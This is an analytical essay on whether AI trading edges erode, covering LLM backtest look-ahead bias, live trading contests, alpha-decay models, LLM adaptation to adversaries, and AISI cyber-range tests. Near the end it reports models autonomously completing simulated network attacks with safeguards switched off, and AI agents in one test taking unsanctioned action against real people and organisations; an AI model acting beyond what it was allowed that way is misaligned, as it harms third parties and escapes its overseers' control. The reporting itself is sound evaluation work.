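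A program that searches for new patterns and then trades on them is also a trader. If it meets the conditions on computing time and continuity, the criterion applies to it just as it does to a program that uses one fixed pattern. Against prices that satisfy the criterion, it may profit for a long time, but not without limit.

Requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price avoids a version of the diagonal argument. A statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, there is no price at which buying and selling balance. If the orders must change gradually, there is some price in between at which the trader does neither.

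Real markets are much weaker than this. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing resources and may take extremely long to learn a pattern. The criterion also allows any finite profit, even one larger than a real fund would ever earn.

Yudkowsky has applied the same relative notion to AI systems. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to you, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. An efficient agent might still misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you could not know beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too high. Its choice of strategy is efficient if you cannot think of a better way to achieve its goals. In Arbital's example, an ordinary person should assume that a modern chess program's strange-looking move is good.

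That assumption can fail when someone has studied the program. Once people learned the ring attack on KataGo, for example, they could predict one of its errors and win. A system can therefore stop being efficient relative to its opponents without any change in the system or in their general ability.

Efficiency also depends on whether anyone gains by correcting an error. Arbital observes that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a bad chief executive, because many traders had known about the mistake for years. The mistake persisted because they couldn't profit from correcting it. One commenter objects that efficiency relative to all humans is a needlessly high standard, since an AI system could have large effects even if people could predict some of its errors. Likewise, a system trading in markets only needs to be better than the people it trades with.

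### When rivals acquire the same resources

A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that in Medallion's kind of business, a firm that spends more on researchers, computers and data has more of an edge over its rivals. If so, the edge can disappear when rivals spend more too. Harvey expects this to happen to Medallion, and told Whyte that it is "just a matter of time" before others work out its algorithms.

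A simple model shows how much such an advantage might be worth. Suppose two firms compete for $100 million a year in trading profit, and each receives a share in proportion to the amount of research it does. If research costs both firms the same, each does best by spending $25 million to receive $50 million, which leaves it with $25 million. Suppose one firm then obtains an AI system that halves its cost of research. After both adjust their spending, that firm keeps about $44 million and its rival about $11 million. If the rival then obtains an equally good system, both firms do twice as much research as they did at the start, and each again keeps $25 million.

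With ten equally equipped firms instead of two, each would spend $9 million and keep only $1 million. Better tools would still help them find more patterns, but the extra research would not increase the $100 million they divide. The total would grow if the tools opened up profits that nobody could reach before, at least until the firms exhausted the new patterns.

A rival can buy the same computers as Renaissance, but it can't easily buy decades of carefully kept research or the loyalty of the people who did it. Renaissance's Medallion fund earned some of its highest returns after 2005, when many competitors already had powerful computers and large research teams. An advantage that combines a widely available tool with private data and experience could last much longer than one that depends on the tool alone, which should last only until others learn to use it.

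## AI systems as traders: backtests, live accounts and shrinking signals

Every trading firm can rent the same language models, so an advantage that comes from the model alone should be among the first to disappear. To test this, researchers must first measure how well the models trade. They can run a backtest, which applies a strategy to past data, or let a model trade live. Backtests can cover many years, but a language model's training data may already include what happened in those years. Live trials avoid this problem, but most have lasted only a few weeks.

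### Models that remember the test period

Suppose an analyst asks a language model how it would have traded Nvidia's shares in 2023. The model's training data include articles about the shares' enormous rise that year, so it recommends buying. The answer looks like a good forecast but relies on information that was unavailable at the time, a problem called look-ahead bias. Saul and colleagues also had to check for this bias when they tested their malware rules.

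Even a little memory can make a worthless strategy look excellent. If a model remembers whether a share rose or fell in 20% of cases and guesses in the rest, its success rate in a backtest is

(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 60%.

A model that guesses at random would be right about 50% of the time in live trading. In a backtest, it could match the 50.75% that a former executive reported for the Medallion fund by remembering 1.5% of the outcomes and guessing the rest.

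Hiding the companies' names does not reliably solve the problem. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) cites research in which models recognised companies from other details. It also cites a study in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made far larger errors for later dates.

To see how much memory affects trading results, Benhenda ran the same simulated trading system in two six-month periods. At the start of each month, the system divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Holding these shares would have earned 25.3% from April to September 2021 and 24.8% from July to December 2024. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 had training data that covered the first period but ended before the second or around its start. Three other models, which the company PiT-Inference sells for backtesting, had training data that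 ended in January 2020, before both periods.

The table gives each model's return minus the return from holding the shares, in percentage points. Benhenda calls this difference alpha, although it does not adjust for risk.

| Model or rule | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, larger version | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
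| PiT-Inference, small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| PiT-Inference, medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| PiT-Inference, large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Trading at random | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The models that could remember 2021 did much better in that year, which is what look-ahead bias would produce. But the test is small, with five shares and six monthly decisions in each period. Random trading and buying recent losers, which involve no memory, also did more than 10 points worse in 2024, so changes in the market may explain part of the models' decline. Benhenda argues that larger models decline more because they remember more, but the larger of the two Llama versions declined less.

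None of this decline came from opponents responding to the trades, which were simulated and so invisible to them. But an investor who saw the 2021 results and then started trading with real money would see a strong record collapse, just as if rivals had copied the strategy. Anyone who claims that opponents eroded an AI system's advantage therefore has to show that the advantage was real.

### Headlines published after the training cutoff

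One solution is to test a model only on events after its training data end. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) did this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* with a version of GPT-4 trained on data up to September 2021. They asked it whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good, bad or neutral news for the companies' share prices. The headlines in the October 2025 version of the paper run from October 2021 to May 2024.

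A share price often reacts to news in two stages. If a company announces a large contract overnight, its shares might open 5% higher and then drift up another 0.3% over the next day or two. GPT-4 predicted the first stage so well that a portfolio based on its ratings of overnight headlines would have gained from the initial reaction on 93.3% of days. But nobody could have earned that gain, because the first price at which a reader of the news could buy already included it.

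The drift was harder to predict, but traders could act on it. Buying shares with good news and selling short those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the strongest drift in small companies and after bad news. Prices responded almost fully to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but more slowly to news that is harder to interpret, such as share dealings by a company's executives.

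Trading costs could easily use up this return. If the strategy replaces all its positions every day, each dollar bought and the matching dollar sold short together require four trades: a purchase, a sale, a short sale and a repurchase. At 0.085% per trade, costs would equal the entire 0.34% return. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

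The strategy also became less profitable over time. The next table shows its yearly Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk. The last column is a rough standard error, assuming daily returns are independent.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

### Whether rivals caused the decline

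Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors began using language models to read the news, so prices adjusted faster and drifted less afterwards. Their theoretical model predicts this but also implies that some drift will remain, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. They rightly call the evidence only "suggestive".

The timing fits only partly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and most of the fall from 6.54 to 3.68 must have happened by then. That fall is more than half of the total decline. Some funds were using older language software before ChatGPT, but there is no obvious reason for it to have spread so quickly in 2022.

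Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The difference between the first and last figures is 5.3, with a standard error of about 2.6, so it is only just statistically significant. None of the changes from one period to the next is significant by itself.

GPT-4's knowledge was also out of date by 2024, when it was rating news about products, executives and lawsuits that had appeared since its training data ended. Its ratings could have become less accurate for this reason even if no other trader had used a language model. That decline would come from ordinary changes in the world, and a newer model could correct it.

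McLean and Pontiff supported their case for erosion by showing that trading volume and short selling changed after publication. Similar evidence would help show whether language models caused the drift to shrink. If they did, funds that use them should have started trading sooner after each headline, and the drift should have shrunk most in shares that are cheap to trade.

### A model that searches for its own information

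A later system found profitable shares even among large companies, where competition is strongest. In April 2025, Chen and Pu began asking a language model each day to rate every share in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US companies (*Autonomous Market Intelligence*, 2026). The model searched the web, chose its sources and scored each share from −5 to 5. They recorded the scores before the next day's trading, so the results could not have influenced the scores.

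They simulated buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the opening of each trading day and selling them at the next day's opening. By January 2026 this portfolio had gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for momentum and five other common influences on returns, they estimated an alpha of 0.184% a day. Trading costs would have reduced that alpha by less than a tenth.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its t-statistic of 2.46 implies a standard error of about 0.075 percentage points, so the true alpha could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.33% a day. The portfolio also gave the largest companies the most weight, so a few lucky choices could have had a big effect. When Chen and Pu added lower-rated shares, the alpha quickly shrank, and the worst-rated shares did no worse than the market.

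That last result contrasts with Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that the drift was strongest after bad news. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is easy to recognise online, whereas companies disguise bad news and social media users encourage others to buy after a fall. The choice of companies could also explain the difference, since Lopez-Lira and Tang found much of the drift in small ones.

If the alpha is real, it weakens the idea that rivals using language models had already used up the opportunities such models could find. A better model with web access may have found new ones after headline ratings became less useful. But nine months is too short to measure how fast the new advantage fades. Chen and Pu also used the latest available version of the model, so improvements in the model could hide any decline in the value of what the earlier version had found.

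### Does refreshing the signals help?

A system could also keep its advantage by replacing its signals regularly. *AlphaCrafter*, by Yuan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), describes a trading system that automates this. Language-model agents propose factors, which are formulas that score each share using data such as its price, trading volume or earnings. The system keeps a factor if it predicted returns well enough in past data, retests it at regular intervals and removes it if it fails. Other agents choose the factors that seem to suit current market conditions and turn them into trades.

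Yuan and colleagues measured how well factors kept predicting returns over four half-years from January 2024 to January 2026, in the Chinese CSI 300 and the American S&P 500. They used the information coefficient, which is the correlation between the scores a factor gives to shares and the shares' later returns. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0.02 is small but can be useful across hundreds of shares. The coefficient for AlphaCrafter's factors stayed at around 0.02. For a fixed set of 20 standard factors, it fluctuated widely and was sometimes negative. A set of 20 that the researchers chose again in each half-year did consistently well.

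The comparison between the two standard sets is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose the refreshed set using data from the same half-year they measured it on. Suppose none of the 158 factors in the standard collection has any value, and their measured coefficients vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best 20 in any half-year will then average about 0.016 by luck alone, and a trader could not have chosen them in advance.

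AlphaCrafter's steady results don't have this flaw, but the language model behind them, Claude Opus 4.6, may have been trained on text about some of the events in the test period. In a separate backtest, Yuan and colleagues replaced the agents that discover factors with the fixed standard collection. The annual return fell from 18.9% to 16.6% in China and from 15.7% to 14.0% in the United States. These drops support refreshing the factors, but each is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs of the same system, about 3 points.

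The cleanest test ran from March to June 2026, after the training data of all the language models ended. The systems traded simulated money through a real broker's interface. With Claude Opus 4.6, AlphaCrafter earned 16.3% a year in the US market, slightly more than in the backtest, but only 10.7% in China. The annual return of an ordinary neural network trained on data from 2016 to 2022 fell from 16.3% to 7.5% in the United States and from 20.1% to 3.2% in China. A simple, unchanged trend-following rule from the 1970s earned 18.8% in the US market, up from 7.9% in the backtest. We can learn little about decay from three and a half months of trading, because even a fixed rule's return can more than double between periods.

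Trading with play money also leaves out part of the process that erodes signals. The orders did not change prices, so rivals could not learn from them, and the system could not weaken its own factors by trading on them.

### Language models with trading accounts

The best-known live trial is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

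| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Some reports give slightly different results. Asianet Newsable, for example, puts GPT-5's loss at 62.66%, while the model's balance in the table implies 59%. The ranking depended on the closing date, because DeepSeek had been more than $13,000 ahead before the market turned.

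According to the technical post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 gave the models only numerical market data and no news, and did not expect any of them to do well. The company's founder told ForkLog that language models handle such data poorly. Nof1 also warned that early results "may be the result of luck".

The models did no better with shares. A Bloomberg report of May 2026, carried by ThinkAdvisor, describes four later contests in which eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks. Each model started every contest with $10,000. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

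The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a longer trial in which ten models traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026. Each had $100,000 and the same tools and live data. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports returns ranging from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, which had made a profit in Alpha Arena's first season. GPT-5.4 took few risks and roughly broke even. Trading more often did not lead to better results. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and at least DeepSeek and Claude lost money.

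All these models came out before mid-2026, and comparable results for newer ones do not seem to be available yet. Nof1 was planning another season in which models could search the web, think for longer and use more data. The earlier failures may not predict how a better model with better tools would do.

### Why these losses are not erosion

Most of the models in Alpha Arena lost money within two weeks, so there is no sign that they had an advantage that opponents could have eroded. Fees and leverage can cause such losses even if opponents don't adapt.

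Suppose each trade covers $10,000 of shares and costs 0.02%, or $2. A model with no skill would lose on average about $316 to costs over 158 trades, and $2,836, more than a quarter of its account, over 1,418 trades. Borrowing increases the cost because it makes each trade larger relative to the account.

Leverage also makes results more extreme. If a model with $10,000 holds positions worth ten times its account, a 5% rise in price takes the account to $15,000. If the model then increases its position to $150,000 and the price falls by 5%, it loses $7,500. The account is left with $7,500, a quarter less than it started with, although the price is almost back where it began.

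The trials were also far too short to detect an ordinary advantage. Over two weeks, a strategy would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 10 for its expected profit to be two standard errors above zero. Over six weeks, it would need about 6. To detect a fall in a strategy's Sharpe ratio from 2 to 1 with the same confidence, researchers would need about eight years of returns from before the fall and eight from after it. They could shorten this time by running many accounts whose results were largely independent.

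A single account may not even measure one model reliably. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaForgeBench* that the same model often makes completely different trades when it runs again on identical data, even with settings that should remove randomness. Models also sometimes buy immediately after selling, or the reverse, because they treat each decision as a new problem. Zhang and colleagues propose asking models to write a trading strategy as a program instead. The program makes the same trades whenever it runs on the same data, so researchers can test the strategy separately from the model's erratic behaviour.

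When many models enter a trading contest, at least one will usually make money by luck. If each of eight models has an independent 30% chance of making money, the chance that at least one does is 94%. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests and found a profitable model in every one, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. The same report cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. This shows some forecasting skill but not a trading advantage, because share prices may already reflect the same forecasts.

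Public contests may also leave out the best systems. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same models to do better inside a hedge fund with private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has not yet seen a lasting edge from any trading bot he follows. But he expects people who find one to stop talking about it, because trading pays better than publicity. The available results are therefore better evidence about general-purpose models trading alone than about what professional funds can do with them.

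### A model of shrinking half-lives

If AI systems do find profitable patterns, how much faster will those patterns disappear as more firms use such systems? Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, propose the formula

h = ln 2/(θ + δ).

Here h is a pattern's half-life, θ is the rate at which its return fades without AI traders, and δ is the extra rate caused by their trading. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months. For a half-life of 18 months, the total rate has to be 0.0385, so δ must be about 0.0265.

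A pattern that initially returns 10% a year would return about 6.5% a year after three years at the slower rate of decay, and 2.5% at the faster rate. A fund would have a year and a half to replace half of a pattern's value, down from nearly five years.

In the model, δ grows with the number of institutions, the share of them that use AI, how strongly they trade and how similar their systems' signals are. Meng and Chen assume that 70% of institutions use AI. If δ rises in proportion to that share and nothing else changes, the half-lives are:

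| Institutions using AI | δ per month | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58 months |
| 35% | 0.0133 | 27 months |
| 70% | 0.0265 | 18 months |
| All | 0.0379 | 14 months |

The first 35% to adopt AI shorten the half-life by about 30 months, and the next 35% by about nine. Meng and Chen's formula implies that each new user has a smaller effect than the last, although they write that each one shortens the half-life at an increasing rate.

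In their equations, the rate θ + δ is the speed at which a single mispricing closes, not the speed at which a trading pattern stops working. Random shocks keep creating new mispricings, so the return from using the pattern would fall, but not to zero. With these figures, the pattern's average value would settle at 0.012/0.0385, or 31% of its level without AI traders.

In an extended version of the model, trading also weakens the shocks. New mispricings make up for the loss until AI use passes a threshold. At twice that threshold, the variance of the shocks is a quarter of its original size. This is a version of the race between erosion and replacement in the third premise, but the outcome depends on how fast new mispricings appear, and Meng and Chen only assume a value for that rate.

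The formula can be used to work out the consequences of a given rate, but it is not evidence that AI has shortened half-lives to 18 months, because Meng and Chen took 18 months as an input and calculated δ from it. They based the slower rate, θ, on McLean and Pontiff's results, which already include trading by people who had read the research, so θ is not a purely natural rate.

Meng and Chen's validation is also simulated, using artificial data that they designed to resemble real filings and fund returns. In this data, for example, the portfolios of large institutions became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, and the median quantitative fund's alpha fell from 3.6% to 1.0% a year. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they have not established a causal link. They propose comparing funds that rely heavily on text with other funds before and after each major language model appeared, which would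 be a much better test.

### Do AI traders crowd into the same trades?

Meng and Chen's prediction depends heavily on different firms' systems producing similar signals. They argue that firms train on the same data, copy the same successful methods and imitate new discoveries within days. If so, their model implies that competition pushes the net profit from AI to zero. But the model allows the cost of using AI to differ between firms. Even if the firm that barely finds AI worthwhile makes no profit, one with lower costs or better data can still make money, as Medallion seems to have done among far less successful rivals.

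Crowding could be especially strong among firms that build on the same model. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, studies pretrained models that forecast prices and other time series. Training one from scratch is very expensive, so many firms adapt an existing model, and their strategies inherit its signals and mistakes. Zhang proposes a way to separate the shared model's risk from the risk each firm adds, and to track whether the shared part is losing value. When a better model appears, every strategy built on the old one could lose value at about the same time.

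The models agreed less in the live trials than this would suggest. According to Nof1's founder, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones and Qwen borrowed heavily, although all three had identical instructions. If the same model can also trade differently each time it runs, general-purpose models trading alone may not crowd very closely into the same positions.

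Narrower tasks leave less room for AI systems to differ. GPT-4's headline ratings matched the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, so funds that use capable models to rate the same headlines will probably want to buy the same shares at almost the same time. An advantage from reading public news should therefore shrink faster than one from an open-ended search, where two systems may look in different places.

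## Whether language models can adapt to opponents who study them

The trading trials were too short to show whether a language model can keep an advantage while rivals study it. Ankit Maloo, who works on training AI agents for real-world tasks, argues in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (February 2026) that current models can't, and that greater intelligence alone would not help. If he is right, the third premise, that an AI system cannot replace eroded regularities fast enough, holds for language models until developers train them differently.

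### Training on how a message looks

Maloo begins with a new employee who asks ChatGPT to draft a message asking Priya, an overworked designer, for comments on some mock-ups. ChatGPT writes a polite message that tells her there is no rush. A friend who works in finance judges the text and thinks it is perfect. A colleague who knows Priya predicts that she will put the request behind every other one that has a deadline, and suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the exact problem.

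According to Maloo, developers train language models to satisfy people like the friend. Human raters read each answer in isolation and tend to prefer polite, balanced and cooperative ones. The model gets no feedback on whether the message would have worked, whereas a professional negotiator gets it constantly because the other side exploits every careless concession.

Part of the colleague's advantage is information about Priya, which the employee could have included in the request. To address the rest, Maloo proposes that developers let models deal with other self-interested agents and grade the models on the results, such as whether the review took place or whether they gave away bargaining power. He concedes that this is hard, since nobody knows whether an email was a good move until the negotiation closes.

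Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose one way of opening a negotiation succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 55% of the time. A developer would need about 800 negotiations of each kind before the expected difference was two standard errors above zero. A human negotiator might take years to gather 1,600 results. A company whose AI system starts 10,000 negotiations a week would reach that number in just over a day, though it would still have to wait for them to finish. Simulated opponents would provide results sooner, but a model trained against them might learn habits that don't work against real opponents.

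### What text leaves out

Maloo next argues that language models are trained on text that records the moves people made but not the replies they considered and prepared for. Maloo calls text "the residue of action". For example, when an investor publishes the case for buying a share, the article usually leaves out how much the investor bought, when, and what the investor would do if the price fell. It may also leave out that the investor worded it to avoid moving the price the wrong way.

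This is a stronger form of the second premise, because it implies that much of the skill a model would need is missing from past records. But many records contain replies. A court transcript includes the question, the objection and the judge's ruling, so a model can learn how opponents tend to respond even if no lawyer wrote down why. That knowledge can become outdated when opponents change their responses, as strikers do once they learn what goalkeepers expect. Maloo also accepts that models could catch up by brute force, though he thinks they learn this skill far less efficiently than people do.

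He expects language models to do well in fields that resemble chess, with fixed rules and no hidden information, such as programming and mathematical proof. He argues that poker and negotiation are different because each side hides something and forms a view of the other. He says the best move in chess and Go does not depend on who the opponent is. That is true of perfect play, but KataGo's defeats show that a real program can lose to an opponent who has studied it, even when both players see the whole board.

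### Habits that opponents can exploit

A user can tell a model to bargain aggressively, but Maloo argues that the model will follow this instruction so consistently that a human opponent can learn to predict it. The opponent can make an extreme first offer or invent a deadline, see how the model reacts, and use that knowledge later. Maloo expects people to find that models give way to aggressive offers, interpret vague terms generously and treat bluffs as true.

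Opponents can also make a system's habit harmful to it. In Maloo's trading example, rivals first detect a signal and trade ahead of it, and later fake it. Suppose a system always buys after three large purchases in a row. A rival can make three such purchases, wait for the system's order to push the price up, and sell at the higher price. The system would then do better by not trading on the signal.

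Maloo contrasts language models with the poker program Pluribus, which he says adjusts to being observed. But Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, and its fixed strategy was hard to exploit because it was balanced. A consistent strategy is therefore harmless as long as opponents gain nothing from predicting it.

The same principle can protect a model from bluffs. Suppose a model sells machinery and gives a $1,000 discount to any buyer who claims to have a cheaper offer. If it asks for proof and the buyer has none, it withdraws other concessions worth $3,000. When the model asks for proof with probability p, a bluffing buyer gains on average

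(1 − p) × $1,000 − p × $3,000,

which is zero when p is 1/4. If the model asks at random in slightly more than a quarter of cases, bluffing loses money on average, even for a buyer who knows the exact rate. A developer could add this rule, with a separate program to make the random choice, without improving the model's understanding of people.

However, the right rate of asking for proof depends on the stakes. If a failed bluff costs the buyer only $500, the model has to ask in two-thirds of cases. Erratic behaviour, like that of the models that made different trades on identical data, doesn't provide this protection because nothing keeps the frequencies at the right level.

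### Adaptation with frozen weights

In a footnote, Maloo writes that a model can't adapt to probing during an interaction because it doesn't observe the probing as it happens. This is too strong, because the other side's offers, deadlines and questions are all in the conversation, which the model processes whenever it answers. The model may fail to recognise a test, but it has the information it would need to do so.

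Frozen weights do not prevent learning of this kind. The multiplicative-weights algorithm also uses a fixed formula, and it adapts by applying that formula to a growing record of losses. Language models can likewise pick up a new pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, review research showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out standard learning algorithms in this way.

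Adapting is harder across conversations. Suppose a buyer learns over ten negotiations that a model always offers a better delivery date when the buyer mentions a competitor. The buyer can then mention one at the start of the eleventh, and if the model has no record of the first ten, it will make the same concession again.

A developer can correct this imbalance by storing notes on past negotiations and adding them to the model's input. But the buyer can come back under another name, so the model doesn't find the right notes. The buyer can also exploit the notes by planting a false pattern, for example by paying promptly for small orders until the notes describe a reliable customer, and then defaulting on a large one.

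Maloo acknowledges that people are exploitable too, but says that people, unlike models, learn from it over a career. A developer can speed up this learning by combining the experience of thousands of copies of a model. But the copies share weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a trick that works on one can use it on all of them until the developer updates the model or its instructions.

### Regret in repeated games

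Park and colleagues measured how well language models adapt over a series of decisions. In each round, the model assigned probabilities to a fixed list of actions, and the environment then set the loss for each action. In the basic tests, the model was given all the losses before the next round. The losses changed arbitrarily in some sequences and followed a pattern in others. In further tests, models played repeated games against one another.

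The researchers asked whether a model's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight, grew more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, the average per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner keeps making the same kind of mistake.

In a large share of the loss sequences and games, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. When the models played one another, their behaviour settled into equilibria. But Park and colleagues also found simple cases in which the regret of GPT-4, one of the most advanced models at the time, did not grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

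They offer a theoretical explanation for the successes. Under certain assumptions about the people who produced the training data, a model trained on it behaves like follow-the-perturbed-leader, a known algorithm that adds a random number to each action's total past loss and picks the action with the lowest result. Suppose two actions have total losses of 20 and 23, and the random numbers lie between 0 and 10. The algorithm picks the action with the lower total loss about three times in four, so an opponent can't be sure what it will do.

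However, this algorithm, like multiplicative weights, relies on past totals, so in some games an opponent can profit by switching moves halfway through. A model can therefore have low regret and still be predictable in the way that worries Maloo.

Park and colleagues then trained models directly to keep their regret low, which required no labels for the best action. They proved that for a very simple transformer, this training can produce a known low-regret algorithm. In experiments, the training also helped in the cases where ordinary models had failed. This supports Maloo's proposal to train on outcomes, at least in games where a number measures the outcome of every move.

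The study did not aim to settle whether language models are low-regret learners, and the models it tested are now old. There seem to be no comparable measurements for models from 2025 and 2026. Ordinary regret also leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) calculates losses over several steps, with every player's strategy depending on the history of play. Testing language models this way would show more about how they perform against adaptive opponents.

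### Attacks on networks without active defenders

Finally, Maloo argues that a more intelligent model would still lack the right training. To withstand an opponent, he writes, a model has to recognise that the situation is strategic, identify the other parties and their aims, predict how they will respond, and choose a move that works against any plausible response. He thinks good instructions can help with everything except recognising the situation. But a company that uses a model to trade or to protect its network already knows it has opponents and can tell the model so. His more serious objection is that the model still wouldn't know how those opponents behave, because much of that knowledge comes from outcomes nobody wrote down.

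Computer security offers the best recent evidence on what more capable models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can complete an attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

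AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. On 1 December, AISI published results for a much harder network, Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs for the two newest models. None of the three networks had a person or an AI system responding to the attack.

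| Network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

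With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but not the difference between no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart, in July and mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

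The models also had to find their own route through Zero Energy. AISI had not planted one, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not find a complete one when it reviewed the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they learned on different machines and built their own tools. They therefore did more than repeat attacks from their training data, and they adapted to an unfamiliar network without any change to their weights.

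The test was easier than AISI intended, because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal machines from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows security feature. But AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

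Such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

These results count against the claim that greater capability doesn't help, although they don't separate the effect of general intelligence from that of additional training on cyberattacks. But they don't test the third premise directly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and then left it unchanged while the models attacked it. The software on its machines could block known threats automatically, but nobody studied the attack and changed the defence. The network was in the same position as a frozen model, which stays fixed while its opponents adapt.

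### Attacks on networks with active defenders

A few experiments have included defenders who respond. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled the attacker, which had 60 minutes to collect "flags", pieces of data that mark a successful break-in. With the same model defending, it collected:

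| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender in control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

On the smaller network, the defender on a single machine secured its web server within five minutes, but the attacker then broke into a second web server with the same flaw and still took four flags. A language model can therefore work around a defence within a single session. When one defender controlled all six machines, it secured them within three minutes, and the attacker found no way in. The cheapest complete defence of the larger network cost $1.31 in model fees.

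These defences were so effective partly because they did not have to keep the network useful. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that no server was reachable, which a company with customers could not accept. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite earlier contests in which AI defenders fixed flaws more often than AI attackers broke in, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when a fix also had to leave the service working.

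Results were mixed on two more realistic networks. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had passwords and full information about the network. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a corporate network, the attacker took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines than it had without a defender. When a smaller model defended the corporate network, it detected the attacker ten times faster but failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

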